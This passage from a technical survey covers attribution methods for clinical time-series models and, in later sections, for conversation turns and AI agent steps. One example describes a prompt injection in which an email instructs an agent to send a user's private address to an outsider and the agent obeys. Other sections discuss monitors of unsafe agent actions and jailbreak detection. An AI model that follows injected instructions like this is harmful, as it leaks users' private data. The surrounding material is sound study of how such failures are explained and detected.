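the prediction with all the new measurements minus the prediction with none of them. (Their model reads only a fixed number of recent hours, which the notation leaves out.) The value of a set $S$ is the part of this change that it produces alone, $v(S) = f(x_{1:t-1}, \tilde{x}_t^S) - f(x_{1:t-1}, \tilde{x}_t^{\varnothing})$, and each new measurement receives its Shapley value, here its average effect on $v$ over all orders of adding the new measurements.

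If forward-filling gives the same predictions for this patient as before, the predicted risk is 0.10 with neither new reading, 0.50 with only the blood pressure, 0.08 with only the oxygen reading and 0.40 with both. The better oxygen value lowers the predicted risk by 0.02 on its own but by 0.10 once the model has the low blood pressure, so the two readings interact.

| Order of adding | Blood pressure | Oxygen saturation | Sum |
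|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Oxygen first | +0.32 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.36 | −0.06 | +0.30 |

The shares add up to the 0.30 rise, and their signs show that blood pressure raised the risk while oxygen lowered it slightly.

When there are many new measurements, there are too many orders to try, so DeltaSHAP samples 25 at random. It then rescales the shares to make them sum to $\Delta$. The rescaling is unnecessary because the movements in each order already add up to $\Delta$. If 15 of the 25 orders began with blood pressure, the shares would be 0.368 and −0.068, which sum to 0.30 without rescaling. Kim and colleagues report identical results with and without it.

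The change that DeltaSHAP explains can differ from the one on the screen. The screen shows the current prediction minus the previous hour's, while $\Delta$ is the current prediction minus a prediction for the same hour with the old values repeated. If the risk was 0.08 an hour ago, would be 0.10 now with the old values repeated, and is 0.40 with the new measurements, the screen shows a rise of 0.32 and the shares explain 0.30 of it. In an hour with no new measurements, $\Delta$ is zero, so DeltaSHAP leaves any change in the displayed risk unexplained.

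Forward-filling also means comparing the newest reading with the previous one instead of with a generator's prediction. Suppose a temperature climbs steadily from 37.9°C to 38.3°C and then 38.7°C. A generator that has learned such trends would predict about 38.7°C, so WinIT's first score for the latest reading is close to zero. DeltaSHAP compares 38.7°C with 38.3°C and attributes to the reading any change in predicted risk caused by the extra 0.4 degrees. A doctor needs DeltaSHAP's comparison to see what has changed since the last reading and WinIT's to find surprising readings.

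#### Tests on decompensation and sepsis

Kim and colleagues compared DeltaSHAP with eight other methods on two tasks, each using an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In MIMIC-III, the model predicted whether a patient would decompensate, or severely deteriorate, within 24 hours, with 2.5 million predictions from about 41,000 intensive-care stays. In the 2019 sepsis competition data, it predicted whether a patient would develop sepsis within 12 hours, with 1.1 million predictions from about 40,000 stays. About 2.5% of the predictions in each set had a positive label.

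The main test forward-fills the top-ranked quarter of the current hour's new measurements, one after another. The cumulative prediction difference (CPD) after $k$ removals is the total movement of the prediction so far,

$$\mathrm{CPD}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big| f(X_{j-1}) - f(X_j) \big|,$$

where $X_j$ is the record after $j$ removals. The team's main score, AUPD, is the average of $\mathrm{CPD}(1), \dots, \mathrm{CPD}(K)$, where $K$ is the number of removals. This average rewards a ranking that puts the most influential measurement first. AUPP is the corresponding score when the lowest-ranked values go first, and there a small number is better. A third score is the average change in the model's AUC as the top-ranked measurements disappear. The table gives all values multiplied by 10,000.

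| Method | AUPD, MIMIC-III | AUC change, MIMIC-III | AUPP, MIMIC-III | AUPD, sepsis | AUC change, sepsis | AUPP, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.20 | 274 | 21.58 | 1.13 | 133 | 3.58 |
| GradSHAP | 6.20 | 120 | 19.68 | 0.96 | 104 | 3.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.46 | 404 | 14.51 | 2.28 | 176 | 2.42 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.95 | 403 | 14.35 | 2.24 | 171 | 2.45 |
| Occlusion | 13.55 | 327 | 14.14 | 2.34 | 195 | 2.37 |
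| Occlusion with sampled values | 13.08 | 311 | 15.14 | 3.27 | 208 | 1.03 |
| FIT | 12.60 | 408 | 16.16 | 2.15 | 209 | 3.08 |
| WinIT | 10.06 | 202 | 16.56 | 1.27 | 136 | 3.23 |
| DeltaSHAP | 22.59 | 395 | 3.04 | 3.68 | 219 | 0.89 |

The paper's headline claim of a 62% improvement refers to AUPD on MIMIC-III, where DeltaSHAP scored 22.59 and the runner-up, DeepLIFT, scored 13.95. On the sepsis data, DeltaSHAP led the runner-up by 13%. But by the change in AUC, DeltaSHAP came fourth on MIMIC-III, just behind FIT and the two gradient methods, and first on sepsis.

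Most of the 62% seems to come from forward-filling. When Kim and colleagues filled in zeros instead, DeltaSHAP's AUPD on MIMIC-III fell to 8.49, lower than all but two of the rivals. Averaging over orders contributed very little, since a single random order already gave 22.14. The test also removes measurements by forward-filling, so it favours a method that uses the same replacement. Forward-filling has no effect on a value that the system had already carried forward. A method that scores every variable can choose such values for removal, but DeltaSHAP can't, because it scores only new measurements. The test is still reasonable for a ward, where the practical alternative to a new measurement is the old value. It shows that DeltaSHAP does well when new measurements are compared with old values, but not that its way of dividing credit is better in general.

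Kim and colleagues also inspected individual patients. In one case, oxygen saturation fell from 92% to 60%, and DeltaSHAP ranked this drop as a key reason for the higher risk, in line with published medical findings. Such cases are easier to judge than the gradual changes that Hardt and colleagues' raters saw. One patient in Hardt's study had a mean blood pressure of 74, which is not alarming by itself but was a clear drop from 95.

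#### No score for earlier hours

DeltaSHAP scores only the current hour's measurements, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss delayed effects. If a laboratory result from 2 pm begins to raise the prediction at 4 pm, DeltaSHAP can credit the 4 pm measurements or nothing at all. Like a prefix difference, it credits interactions with earlier hours to the current hour, but then divides the total among that hour's measurements. Its advantage over FIT and WinIT is that these shares have a direction, add up to the total, and are quick enough to compute at every update.

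WinIT has the opposite strength, and it does better against FIT when a test includes earlier hours. It trailed FIT in most of the comparisons above, which remove only current measurements. In the later *Delta-XAI* comparison, which covers the whole window, the measurements WinIT picked changed the prediction far more than FIT's did. For survival predictions, Nguyen and Guilloux divide each vital sign's history into time intervals and give each interval its own Shapley value, so an old measurement can still receive credit.

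## Re-scoring earlier measurements when the prediction moves

In *Delta-XAI*, Kim and colleagues re-score every measurement in the model's window each time the prediction moves, to capture the delayed effects that DeltaSHAP misses. They adapt 14 existing attribution methods to this task and add a new one, SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients).

### Treating a change as a prediction

The models in *Delta-XAI* read only the latest $W$ hours of a record. To explain how the prediction moved between two times $T_1$ and $T_2$, Kim and colleagues define a new function, which they call a wrapper:

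$$g(x_{T_1-W+1:T_2}) = f(x_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(x_{T_1-W+1:T_1}).$$

With a 48-hour window and a gap of one hour, $g$ takes 49 hours of data, runs the model on the first 48 and on the last 48, and returns the difference. An attribution method can then explain $g$ as if it were an ordinary model. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and that without a lactate reading from five hours ago the two predictions would have been 0.08 and 0.25. The rise would have been 0.17 instead of 0.30, so the reading's leave-one-out score for the change is 0.13.

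By default, the framework explains the class whose probability rose most. If the predicted risk of deterioration falls from 90% to 70%, that class is "no deterioration", and a positive score means the measurement helped lower the predicted risk. A display that prints positive scores in red would therefore need to base its color coding on which class is being explained.

Ten of the 14 methods accept $g$ without modification, and the other four need adjustments. FIT, for example, compares sets of class probabilities, and a difference between two predictions is not such a set, so the team runs FIT on the original model and adapts its formula.

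### When two explanations can be subtracted

Explaining $g$ takes a fresh computation for every pair of times. It would be cheaper to explain each prediction once and subtract. This is valid for any method that is linear in the model, a condition that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include among their axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients. Since $g$ is the later prediction with weight 1 plus the earlier one with weight −1, its attributions combine with the same weights:

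$$\phi_i(g) = \phi_{T_2,i} - \phi_{T_1,i}.$$

A measurement that lies outside one of the two windows has an attribution of zero there, because it cannot affect that prediction.

Shapley values satisfy the condition because each is an average of changes in the prediction. Adding an input changes $g$ by the change in the later prediction minus the change in the earlier one, and averaging over orders preserves the subtraction. Integrated gradients satisfy it because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Both arguments require a fixed baseline. If one explanation compares the 3 pm heart rate with 0 and the other compares it with 80, the difference in scores also reflects the change of baseline. With a fixed baseline, 24 hourly explanations are enough to explain the change in prediction between any of the 276 pairs of hours in a day, and completeness ensures that the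 score differences for each pair add up to that change.

Learned masks do not satisfy the condition. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced Dynamask, which gives each reading a mask value between 0 and 1. A reading with mask value 1 stays as it is. One version of the method replaces a reading with mask value 0 with an average of the same vital sign over neighbouring hours. An optimiser searches for the mask that keeps the prediction closest to the original while giving only a chosen share of the readings, say 10%, mask values near 1.

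Dynamask's masks are not linear. Halving a model's output should halve the attributions, but a mask that preserves a prediction also preserves half of it, so much the same readings would keep values near 1. This causes two problems when one mask is subtracted from another. Each mask has about 10% of its values near 1, so the differences add up to roughly zero whether the risk rose by one percentage point or by 80. And a blood pressure reading that is essential to both predictions has the value 1 in both masks, so it scores zero even if its effect on the risk grew from 0.05 to 0.50. When Dynamask is applied to $g$ instead, the optimiser selects the readings that preserve the change itself, which explains why this version did so much better than subtracted masks on the intensive-care records.

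### How SWING works

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the input, but Sundararajan and colleagues describe a whole family of methods that use other paths. For a path $\gamma$ that runs from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$, the attribution is

$$\phi_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

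Every such path gives complete attributions. Several proofs single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice of path remains an assumption.

For patient records, the usual straight-line path starts from a window of zeros. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) criticise this choice in *TIMING* because all the readings grow from zero in step, so the path never includes a record in which the relation between earlier and later readings has broken down. Many points on the path are also unlike any record in the training data, so the gradients there may mean little. Their method, TIMING, keeps randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values while the rest grows from zero. SWING instead changes where the path starts and where it goes.

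#### The previous window as the baseline

SWING uses the real window from one hour earlier as its baseline. The slot for the newest heart rate starts at the previous heart rate, and every other slot likewise starts at its value from an hour before. This keeps the path close to the model's training data, but it breaks completeness because the two predictions have different baselines.

Say the predicted risk is 0.20 at 1 pm, 0.30 at 2 pm and 0.60 at 3 pm, and a doctor asks why it rose by 0.30 in the last hour. Integrated gradients distribute 0.30 among the measurements when computed from the 2 pm window to the 3 pm window, and 0.10 when computed from the 1 pm window to the 2 pm window. Subtracting the earlier scores from the later ones leaves scores that add up to 0.20, the difference between the two hourly rises, so they don't explain the full 0.30 the doctor asked about.

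#### Both baselines for both predictions

The repair is to explain both predictions from the same baseline. From the 1 pm window, the attributions add up to 0.40 for the 3 pm prediction and 0.10 for the 2 pm prediction, a difference of 0.30. From the 2 pm window, they add up to 0.30 and 0, which again gives 0.30. SWING averages the two results:

$$\phi_i^{\text{SWING}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\phi_i^{\gamma_{1,2}} - \phi_i^{\gamma_{1,1}}\big) + \big(\phi_i^{\gamma_{2,2}} - \phi_i^{\gamma_{2,1}}\big)\Big],$$

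where $\gamma_{1,2}$ runs from the window just before $T_1$ to the window at $T_2$, and so on. Kim and colleagues credit the averaging with restoring completeness, but either baseline would do this alone, provided both predictions share it. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice between the two. It also ensures that an explanation of the change from 3 pm back to 2 pm has exactly the same scores with the signs reversed.

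#### A path through the real windows

If the two times are a day apart, a straight line between their windows passes through blends of records from different days. For a patient who was fully conscious yesterday and is in a coma today, the midpoint contains half of each category on the coma scale. SWING therefore moves from each hourly window to the next until it reaches the target, so the points in between blend records only one hour apart. When the two times are adjacent hours, this makes little difference because the longest path covers only two hours.

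#### What the scores then measure

SWING scores are relative to the recent past, so a vital sign that has been constant throughout the period scores zero. Suppose a patient's blood pressure has been dangerously low for three days, then oxygen saturation falls, and the model reacts strongly because of the combination. Shapley values with a fixed baseline would raise the scores of the old blood pressure readings by their share of the interaction, whereas SWING gives all the credit to oxygen and any other readings that changed. A doctor can use SWING's scores to see what is new, but not to see why a small fall in oxygen was so dangerous for this patient.

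Following the real course of events can also give an input credit with a surprising sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that a path on which values rise and fall again can give an input negative credit, even when the model's output never decreases as its inputs increase. Suppose a score equals fever times excess heart rate, and both start at 0. The heart rate rises to 2, then the fever rises to 1, then the heart rate falls back to 1. Along this path the fever receives +2 and the heart rate −1, which sum to the final score of 1. A straight-line path gives each of them 0.5. The −1 is correct because the last fall in heart rate halved the score, but a reader who compares only the first and last records would expect a positive number.

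### The comparison on intensive-care records

Kim and colleagues presented *Delta-XAI* at ICLR 2026. Their main test uses five moments from each of 6,221 MIMIC-III patient records and an LSTM that predicts death within 24 hours from a 48-hour window of 32 variables. For each change between adjacent hours, they calculated the CPD of $g$ by forward-filling the 50 top-ranked measurements. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same total for the 50 lowest-ranked measurements, so lower is better.

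Jang and colleagues designed both scores to remove measurements one at a time. If one reading raises the prediction by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, removing both together leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removes them together would rate both as unimportant.

*Delta-XAI* adds "macro" versions, which rank each measurement by its average attribution over the predictions made while it was in the window. The table gives all values multiplied by 1,000.

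| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) | Macro difference (higher is better) | Macro preservation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 22.27 | 18.20 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 24.87 | 26.11 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 16.50 | 27.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | 16.14 | 29.46 |
| Occlusion | 13.14 | 44.02 | 17.79 | 16.92 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 13.15 | 49.80 |
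| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | 7.11 | 12.07 |

SWING's CPD is 22% higher than WinIT's, and its lead in preservation is larger. But WinIT does better on the macro difference, and both FIT and occlusion beat SWING on macro preservation. WinIT's scores average over later predictions, which may help it in a test that does the same. The macro scores matter less for a live alert, because the average for a new measurement includes predictions up to 47 hours in the future.

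According to the paper's abstract, integrated gradients can outperform recent methods. They did so on the sepsis data from the 2019 competition, with a CPD of 2.68 against 1.86 for WinIT, but they ranked eighth out of 15 in the MIMIC-III comparison.

Most of these changes were tiny. The averages for large and small changes imply that the prediction moved by at least 0.1 in only about 1% of the tested moments, so the main results mostly describe hours in which it barely moved. The larger changes are the most likely to set off an alert. SWING scored 397 on them, WinIT 341 and integrated gradients 281, so SWING's lead over WinIT shrinks to 16%.

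SWING also had the highest CPD when the team replaced the LSTM with a convolutional network or a transformer. It did less well on the sepsis data, where it ranked sixth in the macro difference, and on the delayed-spike series that Leung and colleagues created, where its CPD was 318 and WinIT's was 427. But WinIT did very badly on preservation in that series, scoring 398 to SWING's 3, so its lowest-ranked measurements mattered almost as much as its highest-ranked ones.

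#### A gap of 24 hours

Over longer gaps SWING loses its lead in CPD. When the two predictions were 24 hours apart, TIMING scored 58.83, integrated gradients 45.75 and SWING 41.07. SWING still had the best CPP, at 60.29 against 97.93 for TIMING. Kim and colleagues also used this gap to test the parts of their method:

| Version of SWING | CPD | CPP |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.07 | 60.29 |
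| Each prediction explained only from its own baseline | 55.01 | 71.01 |
| Without the previous window as baseline | 40.55 | 80.62 |
| Without that baseline or the path through real windows | 45.82 | 104.05 |

Leaving out the two-baseline average raises CPD by a third but worsens preservation (CPP). That version's attributions do not add up to the change in the prediction. A higher CPD does not guarantee that the scores account for that change, because CPD depends only on their ranking. The paper describes removing both the baseline and the real path as a substantial degradation, but only CPP gets worse, while CPD improves. SWING's extra steps therefore mainly help identify measurements that can be ignored. TIMING has the stronger result for an operator who wants to show a doctor the five measurements behind a day's deterioration.

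These rankings don't measure whether a score has the right sign. The team ranked measurements by absolute value to compare signed and unsigned methods fairly, so SWING would have had the same CPD and CPP with every sign reversed. The evidence on signs comes from selected cases, in which a sharp fall in systolic pressure or a fall in blood pH raised the risk and better oxygen saturation lowered it, all in line with medical knowledge.

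#### Who has tested it

The team that built SWING also designed the wrapper, the test protocol and the macro scores, and three of its members had introduced CPD and CPP a few months earlier in *TIMING*. The choice of tests may therefore favour the method in ways that its designers did not notice, though this does not make the results wrong. Kim and colleagues have published their code, so other groups could check, but as of early December 2026 none appears to have published a test of SWING.

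Independent groups have tested integrated gradients, the method SWING builds on. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares explanations on series whose important points are known, using the area under the precision-recall curve. On one artificial data set, integrated gradients scored 0.752, WinIT 0.507 and Dynamask 0.220. Integrated gradients also scored higher than the other two on a second artificial set and on heart recordings. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) finds integrated gradients faithful on clinical models without attention. Both studies explain single predictions, so they support integrated gradients as a starting point but provide no evidence about explaining changes or about the three modifications.

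### Choosing variables first, then locating their effect

Nguyen and Guilloux's DynSurvX recomputes its explanation over a patient's whole history at each prediction time. It usually explains the expected remaining survival time up to a fixed horizon. To save computation, it examines timing only for the variables that matter overall.

It begins by treating all of a variable's values so far, such as every bilirubin result, as one input. Kernel SHAP estimates a Shapley value $\phi_\ell$ for each variable, and the method converts these into shares:

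$$I_\ell = \frac{|\phi_\ell|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

Only repeatedly measured variables with a share above a threshold move to the next step. To set the threshold, the team sorts each patient's shares from largest to smallest, averages the sorted lists across patients, and places the threshold at the first large drop.

The method then looks for the period in which each remaining variable had its effect. The history starts as a single interval. In every round, DynSurvX computes a Shapley value for each interval, converts the values into shares and splits an interval in the middle if its share reaches

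$$\delta = \min(\xi,\, 1/K),$$

where $K$ is the current number of intervals and $\xi$ is a setting chosen by the user. With $\xi = 0.5$ and two intervals, the threshold is 50%. If the recent half of the bilirubin history has a share of 75% and the older half 25%, only the recent half splits.

In practice, the search ends after a maximum number of rounds or when the qualifying intervals are too short to split, so the resolution of the explanation depends heavily on that maximum. Nguyen and Guilloux give the maximum as one stopping condition. Their other condition, that no interval reaches the threshold, is never met, because the shares add up to one and the largest is therefore at least $1/K$.

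The team tested DynSurvX on simulated patients with five repeatedly measured variables, only two of which affected survival. Its scores were closer to the variables' known importance than those of WindowSHAP, which also gives Shapley values to time intervals, and it used 41–80% less computing time across the three data sets. The scores were most accurate for CoxSig, the survival model with the best predictions. Another model put too much weight on recent values, and a third spread the credit too widely. On records of 312 liver patients, the explanations for two models emphasised blood tests of known importance, such as bilirubin. CoxSig predicted less well on these records, and its explanations emphasised age.

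The team acknowledges that selecting variables before analyzing timing may drop a variable that has a strong effect in one short period but a small overall share. Varying the threshold on the liver data hardly changed the results, but the team recommends repeating this check on other data.

Successive explanations from DynSurvX are also hard to compare. Suppose bilirubin has a Shapley value of −2 years at two consecutive visits, while albumin's goes from −1 to −2. Bilirubin's share falls from 67% to 50%, although its effect has not changed. The intervals may also differ between visits, so there may be no matching scores to subtract. A clinic that wants to know why a prognosis worsened would need to keep the signed Shapley values and use the same intervals at both visits. It would also have to allow for the passage of time, because with a fixed horizon five years after diagnosis, the longest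 possible remaining survival falls from three years to two between the second and third anniversaries, even if the patient is stable.

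## Explaining by conversation turn or agent step

A conversation is already divided into turns, so there is no need to search for stretches worth scoring, as DynSurvX does with a patient's history. The record of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine, is similarly divided into messages, tool calls and results. Treating each turn, message, tool call or result as one input makes the influence table much smaller. For a conversation of 250 tokens in ten turns, the table has 55 entries by turn, compared with 31,375 by token.

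Explaining by turn also suits properties that are spread over many tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) points out that some traits of a reply, such as the persona a chatbot adopts, are like this. Turns are also useful to moderators, who usually want to know which message raised the score when they decide whether to act on an alert.

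### Combining token scores into turn scores

Many attribution methods score tokens, so an analyst has to combine these scores into one per turn. The usual choices are the sum, the maximum and the average. In this invented example, each rule ranks a different turn first:

| Turn | Token scores | Sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 tokens at 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | one at 0.30, nine at 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
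| C | one at 0.50, one at −0.50, eight at 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the sum preserves completeness, but it favours long turns and gives turn C a score near zero, because C's strong evidence for and against the class cancels out. The maximum reflects the strong token for the class in C but not the equally strong one against it, and it misses the evidence spread thinly across turn A. The average corrects for turn length, so one decisive sentence in a long message has little effect on the score.

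If the model has only pairwise interactions, the sum of the words' Shapley values equals the Shapley value of the turn treated as a single input. But if two words in a turn interact with a third word elsewhere, each word receives a third of the effect. The sum for the turn is then two thirds of the effect, whereas the turn as a single input would receive half. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses linearity to justify adding up scores over the words of a response, but it also adds them up over the words of a source sentence, which linearity does not justify.

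Der and colleagues compared sums and maxima for ranking features, which are patterns in a model's internal state that another model has described in words. A judge model given the features of one turn picked that turn out of ten texts in 95.0% of cases when the features were ranked by their maximum and 87.0% when they were ranked by their sum. The sum did better in two of three tests of how fully the features described the turn. These features are not input attributions, but the same trade-off between distinctive detail and general content probably applies to attributions. Sometimes the choice matters little. For example, *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports the same overall trend with either rule.

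An analyst can remove whole turns instead of scoring tokens, which avoids having to choose how to combine token scores. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that scores from removing whole words depended less on how the recording was represented than scores combined from smaller units did.

### Incremental attribution of an agent's action

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, explain why an agent took a particular action, whether or not the action was a mistake. They divide the agent's record into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, each of which is one message, thought, tool call, tool result or retrieved memory. Then they replay the record to the model one component at a time. After each component they compute the log-likelihood of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took, which is the logarithm of the probability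 that the model would write exactly that text next:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}.$$

The component's score is the gain $g_i$, a prefix difference computed from the log-likelihood of a later action instead of a class score.

In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to read an email about a project. The email contains an instruction to send the user's private address details to an outsider, and the agent obeys. Suppose the log-likelihood of sending the details is −70 after the user's request, −68 after the agent's call to the email tool and −15 once the email text appears. The call then scores 2 and the email 53. (These numbers are invented, but the email also received the highest score in the actual case.)

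A second stage looks for the sentences responsible within a high-scoring component. For each sentence $s$, Qian and colleagues add two quantities: the fall in log-likelihood when they delete $s$, and the log-likelihood given $s$ alone minus that given the whole prefix. The log-likelihood given the whole prefix cancels, which leaves

$$\phi_s = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid \text{prefix without } s).$$

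The score therefore compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence.

The evidence for the method is limited. The team built eight records with Llama-3.1-70B, and five people marked the sentences most likely to have led to each action. In 93.75% of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. This tests only the choice of sentences within components that the first stage had already selected. Even so, *AgentDoG* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for agents, adopts the method to explain unsafe actions.

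One case points to a weakness. A user tells a fitness coach agent about a knee injury, and the agent replies with a gentler training plan. When the user later asks to train legs again, the agent recommends low-impact exercises. The highest score goes to the agent's earlier reply, not to the user's message about the injury.

### The benchmark of 1,351 agent records

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test the first stage on a much larger scale in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 records from three existing test suites for agents and labelled one earlier component in each as the main cause of the behaviour to be explained. A tool call and its result count as one component. The behaviours are unsafe actions, refusals, and task-aligned actions, in which the agent does what the user asked.

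The team compared incremental attribution with leave-one-out, which deletes one component from the complete history preceding the action and measures how much the action's log-likelihood falls. The table gives the percentage of the 1,349 scored records in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Behaviour | Position of the cause | Records | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
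| Task-aligned action | any | 409 | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| | directly before | 117 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | two or more steps back | 292 | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe action | any | 531 | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| | directly before | 189 | 41.3 | 85.2 |
| | two or more steps back | 342 | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Refusal | any | 409 | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| | directly before | 205 | 18.0 | 94.6 |
| | two or more steps back | 204 | 12.7 | 44.6 |
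| All | any | 1,349 | 36.9 | 53.7 |

Leave-one-out does better overall because it finds more of the causes that come directly before the behaviour. Across the three behaviours combined, it finds 92% of these causes, while incremental attribution finds 45%. When the cause is two or more steps back, leave-one-out finds 30% and incremental attribution 32%. A rule that always named the component just before the behaviour would be right in 511 of the 1,349 cases (37.9%), slightly more often than incremental attribution. The perfect scores on 117 task-aligned actions mean little, because only the system prompt and the user's request came before the action.

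#### Why the two methods disagree

If the cause is the last component before the behaviour, deleting it leaves exactly the previous prefix, so both methods measure the same fall in log-likelihood for that component. Chen and colleagues divide the leave-one-out score by the length of the text being explained, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The gap between 18.0% and 94.6% on refusals with an adjacent cause must therefore come from the scores of the other components.

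Usually only one component outranked the cause. Incremental attribution had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.554 on these refusals, where a first place counts as 1, a second as 1/2 and a third as 1/3. The score would have been 0.59 if the cause had come second whenever it didn't come first.

The rival isn't identified in the benchmark paper, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. A likely candidate is the system prompt or the first message. Refusals consist largely of stock phrases, which become far more probable as soon as the text looks like a conversation with an assistant. Incremental attribution credits that whole gain to the opening, while leave-one-out gives the opening little credit because the remaining turns still make the text look like one.

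For task-aligned actions, the same redundancy would make leave-one-out understate the influence of the user's request. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the invoice and looks up the account before paying. These steps make the payment predictable even without the request, so deleting the request has little effect, whereas incremental attribution gave it credit when it arrived.

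Another result partly fits this account. For some unsafe actions, the team labelled the earlier steps that spread the attacker's influence and the later steps that carried the action out. Leave-one-out placed more of the later steps in its top three than incremental attribution did in all three test suites. Incremental attribution found more of the earlier steps in two suites, with 46.9% against 21.4% in the larger one, but found none of them in the third.

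Language models did much of the labelling and checking, and the team accepts that some records have other plausible explanations. The labels identify what a reader would call the root cause, which may not be the component that most affected the model.

### Tracing a claim back to its source

The knee-injury case is an example of what *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls provenance collapse. When an assistant turn restates a fact from earlier in the conversation, a later answer can draw on the restatement. In that case, a method that scores the whole transcript in one pass credits the restatement and misses the original source.

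Their main example is a conversation with an airline's support agent, which tells the customer in turn 28 that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim rests on turn 24, where the agent combined the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 with an insurance entry in a tool result from turn 9 and concluded that the customer was eligible. The agent found that entry through a series of lookups that began with the user ID the customer gave in turn 3.

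One-pass attribution misses turns 3 and 23. It gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. An employee checking the promise would look at a message that can't support or refute it.

Tokengeist repeats the attribution at each turn it finds:

1. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence and keeps the top three turns.
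2. If one of these is a user message or system prompt, the trace stops there.
3. If it is a tool result, the trace moves to the assistant turn that called the tool.
4. If it is an assistant turn, the method explains the full text of that turn in the same way, using only what came before it.

The trace can go back as many as eight links. A final step removes any link whose score is less than 85% of the score of the strongest link from the same turn. In the airline case, the trace passes through turn 24 and reaches the customer's messages in turns 23 and 3.

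Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 claims from 622 conversations, for which language models had mapped the chains of sources. With average attention weights as the scoring method, one pass found 11–38% of the original sources, depending on the model and data set, and recursive tracing found 82–94%. Other one-pass methods did better than attention, and one based on text similarity found 58.5% of them on the easier data set. Recursion improved every method.

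High source recall doesn't guarantee a correct path. On the harder data set, recursion combined with text similarity found 76.5% of the sources, but its F1 score for the links between turns was only 14.7. With average attention, the link score was between 50.0 and 55.0 on the same data.

The team attributes the failure of one-pass methods mainly to restatement and less to distance. On the easier data set, among sources within four turns of the claim, one-pass attention found 65.0% of those the claim used directly and 29.9% of those two or three links away. Distance matters too. On the harder data set, one-pass attention found 59.1% of directly used sources within four turns of the claim and 18.6% of those ten or more turns away.

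The source maps record which turns contain the information behind a claim, not what happened inside the model that wrote it. In the harder data set, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's turns, and smaller open models did the attribution. Recursion helped about as much when two of these smaller models traced conversations whose assistant turns they had written themselves.

### From a later action to a running class score

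Both studies explain generated text, not a class label, so neither method could have shown its scores as each step happened. Incremental attribution needs the text of the action before it can score any step. Nobody could have computed the malicious email's gain of 53 when the email arrived, because the agent had not yet sent the address details. If the agent had refused, the same email would have received a score for its effect on the refusal. Tokengeist can trace a claim as soon as the agent has written it, but not before.

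A running class score $p_t$ provides a target to explain from the first turn. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) defines such a score as the probability that the turns so far contain a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a chatbot into breaking its rules). A turn's prefix difference can therefore be computed as soon as the turn ends. The paper's network is an imperfect source of these scores because it was designed for complete conversations. Its upper part is not causal, so it must run again after each turn, and the team trained it only on labels for whole conversations.

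The score must also depend on the earlier turns. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a monitor that rates each chatbot reply together with only the preceding user message. The ratings form a risk curve over the conversation, but earlier exchanges cannot affect later ratings. Rating the whole conversation up to each reply would fix this, but it would require many more calls to the judge model on long texts.

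Switching to a class score doesn't solve the problem of restated facts. Suppose a user mentions that a former partner has moved away and wants no contact, the chatbot acknowledges this, and the user asks how to find someone's new address. The risk score rises from 0.05 to 0.80 at the last message. If the classifier can get the background from either of the first two turns, deleting either one might lower the score only to 0.78, while deleting both lowers it to 0.20. Each turn has a leave-one-out score of 0.02, although together they account for 0.60. Prefix differences assign zero to both turns and the whole rise to the last message, so the methods disagree here, as they did on the film review.

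Tokengeist's recursion could trace the chatbot's acknowledgement back to the user's message. Only the first link, from the class score to the acknowledgement, would explain the score. The second, from the acknowledgement to the user's message, would explain why the chatbot wrote its reply. Because the two links measure different things, adding their scores would not give the change in risk.

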